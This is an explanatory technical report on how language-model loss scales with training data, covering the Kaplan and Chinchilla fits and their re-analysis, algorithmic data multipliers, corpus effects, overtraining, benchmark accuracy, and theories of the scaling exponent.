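# How AI performance scales with training data, and how algorithmic progress has shifted the curve

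## What a data scaling curve is and how it can shift

A data scaling curve shows how a machine-learning system's performance changes with the amount of data it trained on. For large language models, the curve has a regular shape that a formula with three constants fits well. Performance improves with more data, but each further gain requires more data than the last. Engineers use these curves to decide how much text a planned training run needs. Forecasters use them to estimate how long the supply of text will last, which has become a pressing question because the computation used for training is growing much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year and that the computation developers use for training grows fourfold a year.

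Better training methods complicate both uses. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the text, a curve measured on the old method overstates the text needed by a factor of two. Researchers call such improvements algorithmic progress. They usually measure it in computation saved, which can be converted into data saved only under certain assumptions.

### Tokens, loss and compute

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a web corpus of 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. The ratio depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

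During training, a model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower loss is better. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token, and a loss of 2 nats to about 14%. Validation loss is the same average on text the developers kept out of training, so memorizing the training text doesn't lower it.

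A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, and a short rule gives it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the rule against a full count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found that they agreed to within about 10%. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 6 × 10²³ operations.

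### The formula and its exponent

The usual form of the curve is

L(D) = E + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the level the curve approaches as data grows without limit. It is above zero because many sentences have several reasonable next words, so nobody can predict text perfectly. The coefficient B sets the height of the curve above E, and the exponent β sets how fast that excess, L − E, shrinks as data grows. On logarithmic axes, the excess falls along a straight line of slope −β.

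The smaller the exponent β, the more data it takes to reduce the excess loss. To halve it, D has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/β). That factor is about 18 at β = 0.24, which is close to the values Kim and colleagues fitted.

| Exponent β | Data needed to halve the excess loss | Cut in excess loss from 10 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 18 times | 42% |
| 0.28 | 12 times | 48% |
| 0.35 | 7 times | 55% |
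| 0.50 | 4 times | 68% |

Two exponents are comparable only if both describe the excess loss over a floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the total loss without the floor term E and got a data exponent of 0.095. Their curve looks far flatter than one with an exponent of 0.24, but the two exponents come from different formulas, and much of the gap may be due to the missing floor.

Data is only one of the resources that limit a model. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as a function of both model size and data:

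L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

They interpret E as the entropy of natural text, or its inherent unpredictability. A/N^α is the penalty for finite model size, since even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the penalty for training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. The two penalties add up, so more data doesn't reduce the penalty for a model that is too small.

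### Three curves under one name

Researchers plot loss against data in at least three ways, and the resulting curves answer different questions.

The simplest is the fixed-size curve, which shows how loss changes as a model of one size is trained on more text. In the formula, A/N^α is then a constant, and the curve levels off at E + A/N^α instead of at E. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the loss of a one-billion-parameter model falls from about 2.58 at 20 billion tokens to 2.19 at 2 trillion, and no amount of text brings it below 2.04. These numbers are useful for little beyond showing the curve's shape, because Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt part of the underlying dataset and judged the published fit to be faulty.

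A compute-optimal curve lets the model grow along with the data. For any compute budget there is a split between N and D that gives the lowest loss, and the curve runs through those best splits. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find them, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, each roughly as the square root of compute. At the best split the two penalties stand in a fixed relation, A/N^α = (β/α) × B/D^β, so the whole curve becomes

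L = E + B × (1 + β/α) / D^β

The exponent is the same as before, and the coefficient is nearly twice as large. With the published constants, the compute-optimal model for 20 billion tokens has about half a billion parameters and a loss of 2.67, slightly worse than the one-billion-parameter model above. At 2 trillion tokens, it has about 23 billion parameters and a loss of 1.96, compared with 2.19 for the one-billion-parameter model. Someone who mistook the fixed-size curve for the compute-optimal one would conclude that more data would soon stop helping, when the actual problem was that the model was too small.

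The unlimited-compute curve removes the limit on compute. It shows the lowest loss achievable with D tokens of distinct text when model size, number of passes over the text and every other setting can vary freely. Kim and colleagues estimate it by training increasingly large models on the same text and extrapolating to infinite size. This is the relevant curve if text becomes scarce while computation stays plentiful. D now counts unique tokens rather than tokens processed. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two, defining tokens processed as unique tokens times the number of passes. The two counts are equal in ordinary single-pass training. Xu and colleagues find that the additive formula fits poorly when data is repeated, because the penalty for scarce text grows with model size.

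### How a better algorithm moves the curve

A training recipe consists of the model's architecture, the optimizer that adjusts the parameters, the regularization that discourages memorizing, the learning schedule and the rules for tuning all of these. A new recipe can change any of the three constants.

Suppose first that only the coefficient falls, from B_old to B_new. The old recipe matches the new one when their excess losses are equal:

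B_old / D_old^β = B_new / D_new^β

Rearranging gives the data multiplier, the number of times more data that the old recipe needs:

D_old / D_new = (B_old / B_new)^(1/β)

D does not appear on the right-hand side, so the multiplier is the same for small and huge runs. On the logarithmic plot, the line moves sideways by a constant distance. Kim and colleagues derive the same result for recipes that share an exponent and a floor.

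The power 1/β makes the multiplier very sensitive to the slope. At β = 0.24, a 20% lower coefficient is equivalent to about 2.5 times the data, since 1.25^(1/0.24) ≈ 2.5. At β = 0.5, the same reduction is equivalent to only 1.56 times the data. When the curve is flat, a small reduction in loss therefore corresponds to a large increase in data, and a small error in the measured loss causes a large error in the multiplier.

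A steeper exponent instead makes the two lines diverge. If β rises from 0.24 to 0.27, the data the old recipe needs to match the new one grows as the new recipe's data to the power 0.27/0.24 = 1.125. The multiplier then grows as D^0.125, or about 2.4-fold for each thousandfold increase in data. If the two curves cross at one billion tokens, then at a trillion tokens the new recipe matches the old one trained on 2.4 times as much data, while at a million tokens it is worse by the same factor. A laboratory that tested the new recipe only on small runs would therefore reject it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, raise the same possibility for compute, that some algorithms may do worse at small scale and help only at larger scale.

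The remaining case is a change in E, where the multiplier has no upper limit. Suppose two recipes have the same B and β = 0.24, but the new one's floor is 0.07 nats lower. When the new recipe is 1 nat above its floor, the old one needs about 1.35 times as much data to match it. At 0.2 nats above, the old one needs 6 times as much. At 0.07 nats or less, the old recipe can't match the new one with any amount of data.

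A change in the floor can be real on a fixed-size curve, since a better architecture may lower the A/N^α term. With unlimited data and compute, there is good reason to doubt such a change. Kim and colleagues argue that any algorithm that eventually becomes an ideal predictor must reach the same floor, the entropy of the text. Their own fits for three recipes put the floor between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. This spread equals the 0.07 nats in the example, which shows how much an apparent difference in floors could distort a long extrapolation.

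Reported multipliers also depend on the baseline. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) deals with this by fixing one reference algorithm and fitting its curve at a single model size. It uses the curve to estimate how many tokens the reference would need to match each strategy, then compares two strategies by the ratio of these estimates. This avoids fitting a curve for every strategy, but the ratio still depends on the slope of the reference curve.

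### Data multipliers and compute multipliers

Most published figures on algorithmic progress are compute multipliers, which measure how many times more training compute the old algorithm needs to match the new one. Gundlach and colleagues define the multiplier as a function f(C), where the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old one with compute C. Any single multiplier is the value of f at one chosen compute budget.

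The measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend entirely on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of their parameters for each token, with more compute every year. The models' efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when the baseline is the LSTM, the recurrent network that preceded the transformer, but it stays at a factor of two when the baseline is an ordinary transformer.

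A compute multiplier can be roughly converted into a data multiplier. If the best split of compute between model size and data keeps the number of tokens per parameter constant, then the number of training tokens, D, is proportional to the square root of training compute, C. A recipe that needs 100 times less compute would then need 10 times fewer tokens.

The square-root rule assumes that the compute saving comes equally from better use of data and better use of parameters. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes progress as growth in "effective" parameters and "effective" data, where each is the real quantity multiplied by an efficiency factor relative to a reference year. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the two factors multiply, and their growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If a compute multiplier of 100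 came entirely from better use of data, reaching the same loss would take 100 times fewer tokens. If it came entirely from better use of parameters, the model would shrink 100-fold and the token requirement would not change. Under the square-root rule, each contributes a factor of 10.

It also assumes that tokens and parameters should grow in proportion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so it stays constant only if α and β are about equal. If the optimal number of tokens grows as C^b, a compute multiplier of 100 becomes a data multiplier of 100^b. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated b at 0.50 to 0.54 on their main dataset, which gives a data multiplier of 10 to 12, and at 0.47 on computer code from GitHub, which gives about 9. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier estimated 0.27,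 which would give only 3.5.

A new algorithm can change the best ratio of data to model size. Diffusion language models, for example, learn to fill in randomly masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that their exponents are similar to those of ordinary models, but the best split of a given compute budget uses 2.2 to 6.7 times more data and a smaller model. Under the square-root rule, a recipe that cut compute by a factor of four would use half as many tokens. If its best split also used four times the data at a given budget, it would use twice as many tokens as the original recipe.

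Chinchilla shows that compute and data requirements can move in opposite directions. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the compute budget of an earlier model, Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens), to train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times the text, and it performed better. Ho and colleagues estimate that the new allocation rule reduces the compute needed for large models by a factor of two to four. The rule also increased the demand for text, so using the compute saving to forecast data needs would get the direction wrong.

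A method can also improve data efficiency while using more compute. Xu and colleagues add a second prediction task on masked text, which requires an additional forward pass for every batch. They estimate that this helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data.

Commercial developers who want small models that are cheap to run also depart from the square-root rule, which was not meant for such models. Kim and colleagues note that these developers now train on as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 at the compute-optimal point.

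### Recipe and corpus

The formula has no term for the quality of the text. If a developer replaces a raw web scrape with a filtered one, keeps D the same and gets a better model, a fit across the two runs will show a lower B, just as it would for a better optimizer. Historical estimates are especially prone to this confusion because they tend to define algorithmic progress as whatever compute does not explain. The forum post *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* objects to the term, arguing that much of this "remainder after compute" is better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer.

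In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models to test, among other things, a small addition to the transformer that mixes information between neighboring tokens. With the corpus, data order and budget held fixed, the addition saved about 30% of the training tokens needed for the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at 8 billion parameters. That is a data multiplier of about 1.4. It also raised the average over 13 benchmarks by 0.8 points. Changing the corpus had a clearly larger effect, though the comparison is approximate because the benchmark averages are not identical. Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia runs with the same model size and budget in which models trained on Nemotron-CC, a filtered and partly rewritten corpus, scored 3 and 7 points higher than models trained on two other corpora.

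Comparing models from different projects can overstate the effect of architecture. In the same experiments, Allen-Zhu's modified model matched Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with a fifteenth of the training tokens, but the controlled runs suggest that architecture accounts for a data multiplier of only about 1.4. The remaining factor of roughly ten comes from the corpus, the tuning and other differences between the two projects.

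Comparing losses cannot settle such questions when each model is tested on its own kind of text. Gundlach and colleagues point out that loss is relative to the dataset, since some text is easier to predict, so changing the corpus also changes E. Comparing corpora requires testing the models on the same text or on a set of benchmark tasks. Separating the effect of the corpus from that of the model recipe requires varying one while keeping the other fixed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026) compare both, with recipes ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and corpora ranging from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted, while UltraFineWeb is a far larger web scrape with much more sophisticated filtering.

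## Measured curves for current training methods

The simplest way to measure a data scaling curve is to hold the training method and corpus fixed and vary the amount of data. In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained several simple algorithms to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", on up to a billion words of text, when most work on the task used a million or fewer. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text and had not levelled off at a billion words. In 2017, Chen Sun and colleagues found a similar logarithmic trend in image recognition with up to 300 million images, and Hestness and colleagues reported that error falls as a power law in the amount of data.

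Accuracy cannot keep rising linearly with the logarithm of data, because it cannot exceed 100%. Language model researchers mostly measure loss instead, which keeps changing smoothly even where accuracy barely moves.

### The Kaplan and Chinchilla experiments

Kaplan and colleagues measured their data curve with a single transformer of 36 layers and about 700 million parameters. This count leaves out the embedding table, which converts tokens into the vectors that the model works on. They trained the model on subsets of their web corpus, from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and stopped each run when the loss on test text no longer fell. A power law without a floor fits the results:

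L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

Doubling the data lowers the total loss by about 6%. A joint fit across many model sizes gave a similar exponent, 0.103, but it failed on the smallest subset, where one pass over the text took only 40 updates to the model. The standard run of 250,000 steps processes about 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes over even the full corpus. D in this formula therefore counts distinct tokens, which the model could see many times.

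Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, in a single pass over the text. They estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. First, they trained each model size for four different lengths and picked the best model at every level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, which gave a U-shaped loss curve whose lowest point marks the best size. Third, they fitted the formula with both penalties, A/N^α and B/D^β, to all the final losses. Only the third method gives a data exponent, published as β = 0.28.

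Two years later, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of these runs from a published figure by reading the position and color of each point. They dropped five outliers, fitted the same formula to the remaining 240 runs and got

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

The standard error of the data exponent is about 0.02, so the new value is roughly four standard errors above the old one. Halving the excess loss takes about 7 times as much data with the new exponent and 11 times as much with the old one.

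### Why the exponents differ

Much of the gap between 0.095 and 0.366 arises because the formula with the smaller exponent has no floor for the loss. For a model of the size that Kaplan and colleagues used, the re-fitted formula gives a total loss of 6.5 nats at 22 million tokens and 2.6 nats at 23 billion. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes has a slope of only 0.13, although the exponent in the formula is 0.366. As the loss approaches its lower limit, which here includes the penalty for the fixed model size, the same proportional cut in the excess above that limit reduces the total by less and less.

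Training on repeated text probably explains some of the remaining difference. Extra passes help most when text is scarcest, which would flatten the curve. At 22 million tokens, the power law without a floor gives a loss of about 4.0 nats, compared with 6.5 nats for the single-pass formula. At 23 billion tokens, the two differ by only about half a nat. The studies used different text and tokenizers, so their losses are not strictly comparable.

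The two teams also disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.50. The main suspected cause is the use of small models, but Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which had the same length in all of the earlier runs. A model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than a model whose schedule ends at that point, so training on less data looked worse than it was.

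Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, argue that the method of counting parameters matters more. The embedding table is a negligible part of a large model but a big part of a small one. They estimate that a model with 10 million non-embedding parameters has about 10 million more in its embeddings. They used the re-fitted Chinchilla formula to simulate training runs for 20 models, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and left the embeddings out of the count. The best model size then appeared to grow as C^0.78, even though the formula implies C^0.51.

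Pearce and Song also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent for the split of compute was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching from the Kaplan schedule to the Chinchilla schedule moved it only from 0.46 to 0.49, in the opposite direction to the one Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed. These results are good evidence about the split of compute, though the models were very small, and they do not bear directly on the data exponent. Pearce and Song also blame the missing floor for the difference between the two studies' exponents linking loss to compute, which are 0.057 and 0.178.

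Both fits use the same runs, and the exponent changed from 0.28 to 0.366 because the original fit was faulty. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting error over their runs instead of summing it, and the fitting program stopped before it reached the best values. They later confirmed this to Besiroglu and colleagues. They also rounded the fitted exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. For a model like Chinchilla, the faulty fit implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter. The re-fit gives about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used to train Chinchilla.

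Two fits can agree closely on the observed runs and still disagree about how much more data would help. At 100 billion tokens, the predicted loss of an infinitely large model is 2.00 nats with the unrounded original constants and 2.01 with the re-fitted ones. At 10 trillion tokens, the predictions are 1.77 and 1.85. Unlimited data beyond that point would lower the loss by another 0.08 nats under the original fit but only 0.04 under the re-fit.

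### The curve along the compute-optimal path

The exponent β also sets the slope of the compute-optimal curve, because the two penalties keep a fixed ratio at the best split. That ratio follows from a trade-off. With a fixed compute budget, more data means a smaller model. A 1% increase in D lowers the data penalty B/D^β by about β% and raises the model-size penalty A/N^α by about α%. At the best split, the two changes cancel:

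α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

The excess loss is therefore 1 + β/α times the data penalty at every compute budget, so it still falls as D^(−β). With the re-fitted constants, it is 2.05 times as high as it would be for an infinitely large model trained on the same amount of text. Because the curve is so flat, a developer who could train an infinitely large model in a single pass would need only about a seventh as many tokens to reach the same loss (2.05^(1/0.366) ≈ 7), if the formula held that far.

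### Training far past the compute-optimal ratio

Meta trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, on about 15 trillion tokens. That is about 1,875 tokens per parameter, far above the compute-optimal ratio.

The re-fitted Chinchilla formula roughly estimates the benefit of so much text. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it predicts that the loss falls from 2.16 nats at 20 tokens per parameter to 2.02 at 1,875, and that unlimited further text would lower it only to 1.99. Training the model at the higher ratio takes about a fifth more compute than Chinchilla took, yet the formula predicts a slightly lower loss for Chinchilla, 1.97. The developer accepts about 0.05 nats of extra loss to get a model nearly nine times smaller. These estimates extrapolate beyond the data, since the recovered Chinchilla runs stop at 341 tokens per parameter.

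Newer studies have trained models on many more tokens per parameter. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) collects the exponents and training ratios from 24 published experiments. Three of these trained ordinary language models well past the compute-optimal ratio: Sardana and colleagues (2024), Gadre and colleagues (2025), and Li and colleagues (2025), whose formula is called Farseer. The table compares them with the earlier measurements.

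| Study | Amount of data | Metric | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banko and Brill | up to 1 billion words | accuracy | none; accuracy rises with log of data |
| Sun and colleagues | up to 300 million images | image-recognition scores | none; scores rise with log of data |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 22 million to 23 billion distinct tokens | total loss | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 5 to 500 billion tokens | loss above a floor | 0.285 |
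| Besiroglu and colleagues | 240 of the same runs | loss above a floor | 0.366 |
| Sardana and colleagues | 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter | loss above a floor | 0.24 |
| Gadre and colleagues | 20 and 320 tokens per parameter | loss above a floor | 0.24 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.3 to 2,570 tokens per parameter | loss above a floor | 0.33 for a mid-sized model |

The three recent exponents imply that halving the excess loss takes 8 to 18 times as much data. The studies differ in corpus, training recipe, and ratio of training tokens to parameters, so the spread can't be attributed to overtraining alone. Li and colleagues let the exponent vary with model size, while Hoffmann and colleagues' formula keeps it fixed.

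Researchers disagree about whether the curve bends at high ratios of training tokens to parameters. *Sub-Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that gains fall below the power law as data or model size grows, including when small models train on very large amounts of text. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) reports that formulas fitted only to runs at 20 tokens per parameter predicted the losses of overtrained models less well.

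The deviations are modest when the fitted runs already cover a wide range of ratios. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to the runs that used less compute in several published experiments, then predicted the loss of the tenth that used the most. The typical error was about 4% of the loss on the overtrained runs of Gadre and colleagues and about 2% on those of Li and colleagues, much the same as on the original Chinchilla runs. At a loss of 2, a 2% error is about 0.04 nats. That is more than the 8-billion-parameter model above could still gain from any amount of extra text, so the formula isn't accurate enough to determine whether such a model has stopped improving.

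Experimental design accounts for part of the uncertainty in the exponents. Suppose every run uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters, D = kN. The loss is then

L = E + A / N^α + (B / k^β) / N^β

If α and β are nearly equal, as they often are, both penalties shrink together as the model grows. The runs then give a good estimate of the sum of the penalties but a poor estimate of each one. Kricheli and colleagues show that the uncertainty about the two coefficients grows without limit as the exponents approach each other. Varying the ratio makes it possible to estimate the penalties separately. By their proposed test, 11 of the 24 published experiments varied the ratio enough, and three of the other 13 used a single ratio.

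Hu and colleagues (2024) fitted runs with 10 to 60 tokens per parameter and concluded that the best ratio was 192, well outside the tested range. That conclusion may still be correct, but it relies on the part of the fit that the runs constrain least. The optimum estimated from the Chinchilla runs was well within the tested range, but the published exponent was still wrong because of the fitting error.

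The benefit of varying the ratios is less certain for large models. Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, and found that fits with varied ratios predicted new runs better in 97% of comparisons. In published data from larger models, they found a clear benefit in the five collections of fully trained runs, but no reliable benefit when they added five collections that include measurements taken partway through training.

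### Images, fine-tuning and robots

Image models have data curves too, but developers usually train them on the same images many times. Bryant and Liu trained simple networks to recognize handwritten digits from between 10 and 60,000 distinct images. They recorded the lowest validation loss of each run, so the results exclude the harm from training too long. More images lowered the best achievable loss across the whole range. For a given number of images, the loss fell as the networks got larger, then rose again past a certain size. With all 60,000 images, the network with the lowest loss had about 250,000 parameters.

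The Chinchilla formula has no term for this kind of overfitting. It also predicts an infinite loss when there is no data, whereas a model that assigns equal probability to each of ten digits has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Bryant and Liu found typical errors of about 40% when they used the formula to predict the digit runs that used the most compute, and about 17% for a harder task with 100 kinds of object. An exponent measured in single-pass language training therefore doesn't carry over to an image model that repeats its data.

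Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing language model on examples of the answers developers want, so the curve for the new examples depends on what the model learned in earlier training. *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that the effects of fine-tuning data and model size multiply, whereas the Chinchilla formula adds them. Under such a rule, a larger model lowers the excess loss by the same proportion at every amount of fine-tuning data. A curve measured on one pretrained model can then be used to predict the slope of another model's curve, but not its height.

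In robot imitation learning, a robot learns from recordings of people performing a task. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, found that performance in unfamiliar settings improves roughly as a power law in the number of different environments and objects. Once they had enough demonstrations in each environment, adding more there made little difference. The total number of demonstrations is therefore a poor measure of data. Success plotted against that total could rise steadily or level off, depending on whether the added demonstrations came from new environments or from ones already well covered.

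### Accuracy instead of loss

Accuracy can rise very unevenly even when loss falls smoothly. Suppose a question has a ten-token answer and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the average loss on those tokens is ℓ, the model produces the full answer with probability e^(−10ℓ). As the loss halves repeatedly from 0.4 nats, that probability rises from 2% to 14%, 37%, 61% and 78%. With an exponent of 0.366 and no floor, each halving takes about 7 times as much data. The loss falls along a straight line on logarithmic axes, while accuracy is almost flat at first, climbs steeply and then flattens again.

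Multiple-choice tests produce a similar S-shape, with chance as the lower limit. Random guessing among four answers scores 25%, and a model's predictions can improve considerably before its score rises above that. No single exponent describes such a curve, and its slope over a short range mainly reflects how hard the test is for the models being tested.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than 100 training runs, with up to 6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The loss on a given token tended to drop within a fairly short stretch of training, and different tokens dropped at different times. Averaging these steps over a whole corpus produces a smooth curve. Averaging does much less to smooth the curve for a benchmark that depends on a few hundred crucial tokens.

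Lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher score on any particular test. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and scored more than 7 points higher on the MMLU knowledge test. But in the subject scores listed by Hoffmann and colleagues, it did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%. The size of the improvement also varies between tests. When Xu and colleagues added their masked-text task to a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the loss fell by 0.03 nats. Scores rose by 10.2 points on the reading test BoolQ and 2.2 points on the science test SciQ, but two of the eight measures did not improve.

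Accuracy can still be predictable if loss is predicted first. Bhagia and colleagues (2025) did this for OLMo, a family of openly released language models. They trained small models at 20 to 200 tokens per parameter, used them to predict larger models' loss on the correct answers to test questions, and converted that loss into accuracy with a second fitted curve. One target model had 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. Both had more tokens per parameter than any of the small models. Kricheli and colleagues report that the predicted loss was off by 5.2% and 6.6%, and that the predicted accuracy was within 2 points on four tasks.

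Magnusson and colleagues (2025) had less success in DataDecide, a project that tried to use small models to predict which of 25 data recipes would give the best benchmark results at 1 billion parameters. None of the eight scaling formulas they tried did better than ranking the recipes by the results of small models of one size. Ranking recipes is harder than predicting one model's score, because an error of a few points can reverse the order of two similar recipes. Every run also had 100 tokens per parameter, which made complex formulas unreliable. A formula with separate terms for model size and data missed the large models' results by 231% on average, compared with 6.5% for a simpler formula based on compute alone.

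## What theory says sets the slope

Language models have a measured data exponent of roughly 0.24 to 0.37. Theories of scaling are meant to explain why loss follows a power law and why the exponent is so small, but they differ on whether a better algorithm can make the curve steeper. It can if the exponent depends partly on how well the method suits the text. If the text alone fixes the exponent, a better algorithm can only lower the coefficient B.

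### The dimension of the data

A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space of a million dimensions, but real photographs vary in far fewer ways, so they lie near a surface of much lower dimension, called a manifold. The manifold's intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions along it. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) argues that d determines how quickly loss falls.

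Suppose a model divides the manifold into cells of width s and approximates the target in each cell with a linear function. Covering the manifold takes about s^(−d) cells. The approximation error in each cell is proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴. When a language model's predictions are nearly right, its excess loss behaves like a squared error. If the number of parameters N is proportional to the number of cells, the excess loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d).

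Bahri and colleagues (2021) extended this argument from model size to the amount of data. Training examples scattered over the manifold lie about D^(−1/d) apart, and this spacing replaces the cell width. With the same straight-line approximation, the data exponent is also 4/d. Halving the excess loss therefore takes about 6 times as much data at d = 10, where the exponent is 0.4, and about 1,000 times as much at d = 40, where it is 0.1.

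The rule worked well in controlled tests. Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate randomly generated ones with 2 to 19 input features. They estimated d from the distances between neighboring points in the trained network's last hidden layer, and the estimate closely matched 4 divided by the measured model-size exponent.

The 4/d prediction worked poorly for language. The model-size exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. They treat 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, since a target with a simple structure can be easier to learn than its dimension suggests. However, the 0.076 came from a formula with no floor on the loss. The re-fitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 implies a dimension of only about 11, which is much further from the measured value. Both exponents are above the lower limit, but the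 limit is too loose to predict the slope for language.

On this account, architectures have similar exponents because the dataset and the task largely determine d. A better architecture could still steepen the curve by discarding more variation that is irrelevant to the task, which would lower d. Sharma and Kaplan expect the best architectures to have the smallest d, but they did not compare architectures.

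In 1982, the statistician Charles Stone showed that if the observations are noisy and the target is known only to have p bounded derivatives, no method can guarantee a squared error that falls faster than 1/D^(2p/(2p+d)). With p = 2 and d = 40, the exponent is 0.09. This limit applies to the hardest targets of this kind, so an algorithm can do better if it exploits additional regularity in real text.

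### Skills learned in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains the power law without geometry. It assumes that predicting text requires many separate skills and facts, called quanta, and that a model either has or hasn't learned each one. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and models learn the most frequently used ones first.

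Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed in a share of examples proportional to 1/k^(1+a), and a model learns a skill once it has seen τ examples of it. With D training examples, the rarest skill learned, number n, satisfies

D / n^(1+a) ∝ τ, so n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+a))

If every missing skill costs the same loss whenever it is needed, the excess loss is proportional to the share of examples that need a skill beyond number n. Adding up those shares gives n^(−a). Substituting for n gives the data curve:

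L − E ∝ (τ/D)^(a/(1+a))

With a = 0.5, the most common skill is needed in 38% of examples, and the data exponent is 0.5/1.5, or one third. The table shows this case for τ = 100.

| Training examples | Skills learned | Examples that need an unlearned skill |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 | 10 | 24% |
| 260,000 | 100 | 7.6% |
| 8.3 million | 1,000 | 2.4% |
| 260 million | 10,000 | 0.8% |

From each row to the next, the data grows about 32-fold, the number of skills grows tenfold, and the excess loss falls to about a third. Most of the added examples are of skills the model already has, so progress is slow.

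An algorithm that needed only 50 examples per skill would reach every row with half the data. This would be a data multiplier of 2 at any scale and would not change the exponent. To steepen the curve, an algorithm would have to cut the examples needed by a larger factor for rare skills than for common ones, for instance by using common skills to help learn rare ones.

Something similar happened when Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task, in which a network had to learn 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. It learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The theory predicts an exponent of 0.29 for the number of training steps, but the measured value was 0.45. A puzzle half as common took only about 1.75 times as long to learn, instead of twice as long. That difference would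 raise the predicted exponent to 0.35, which explains only part of the gap.

The theory also links the two exponents in the Chinchilla formula. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the model-size exponent is a and the data exponent should be a/(1 + a). Michaud and colleagues noted that the original Chinchilla exponents slightly favored this rule over equal exponents. The model-size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, and the published value was 0.28. The re-fit favors equal exponents instead, because its model-size exponent of 0.348 implies 0.26 for data, but the re-fitted value is 0.366.

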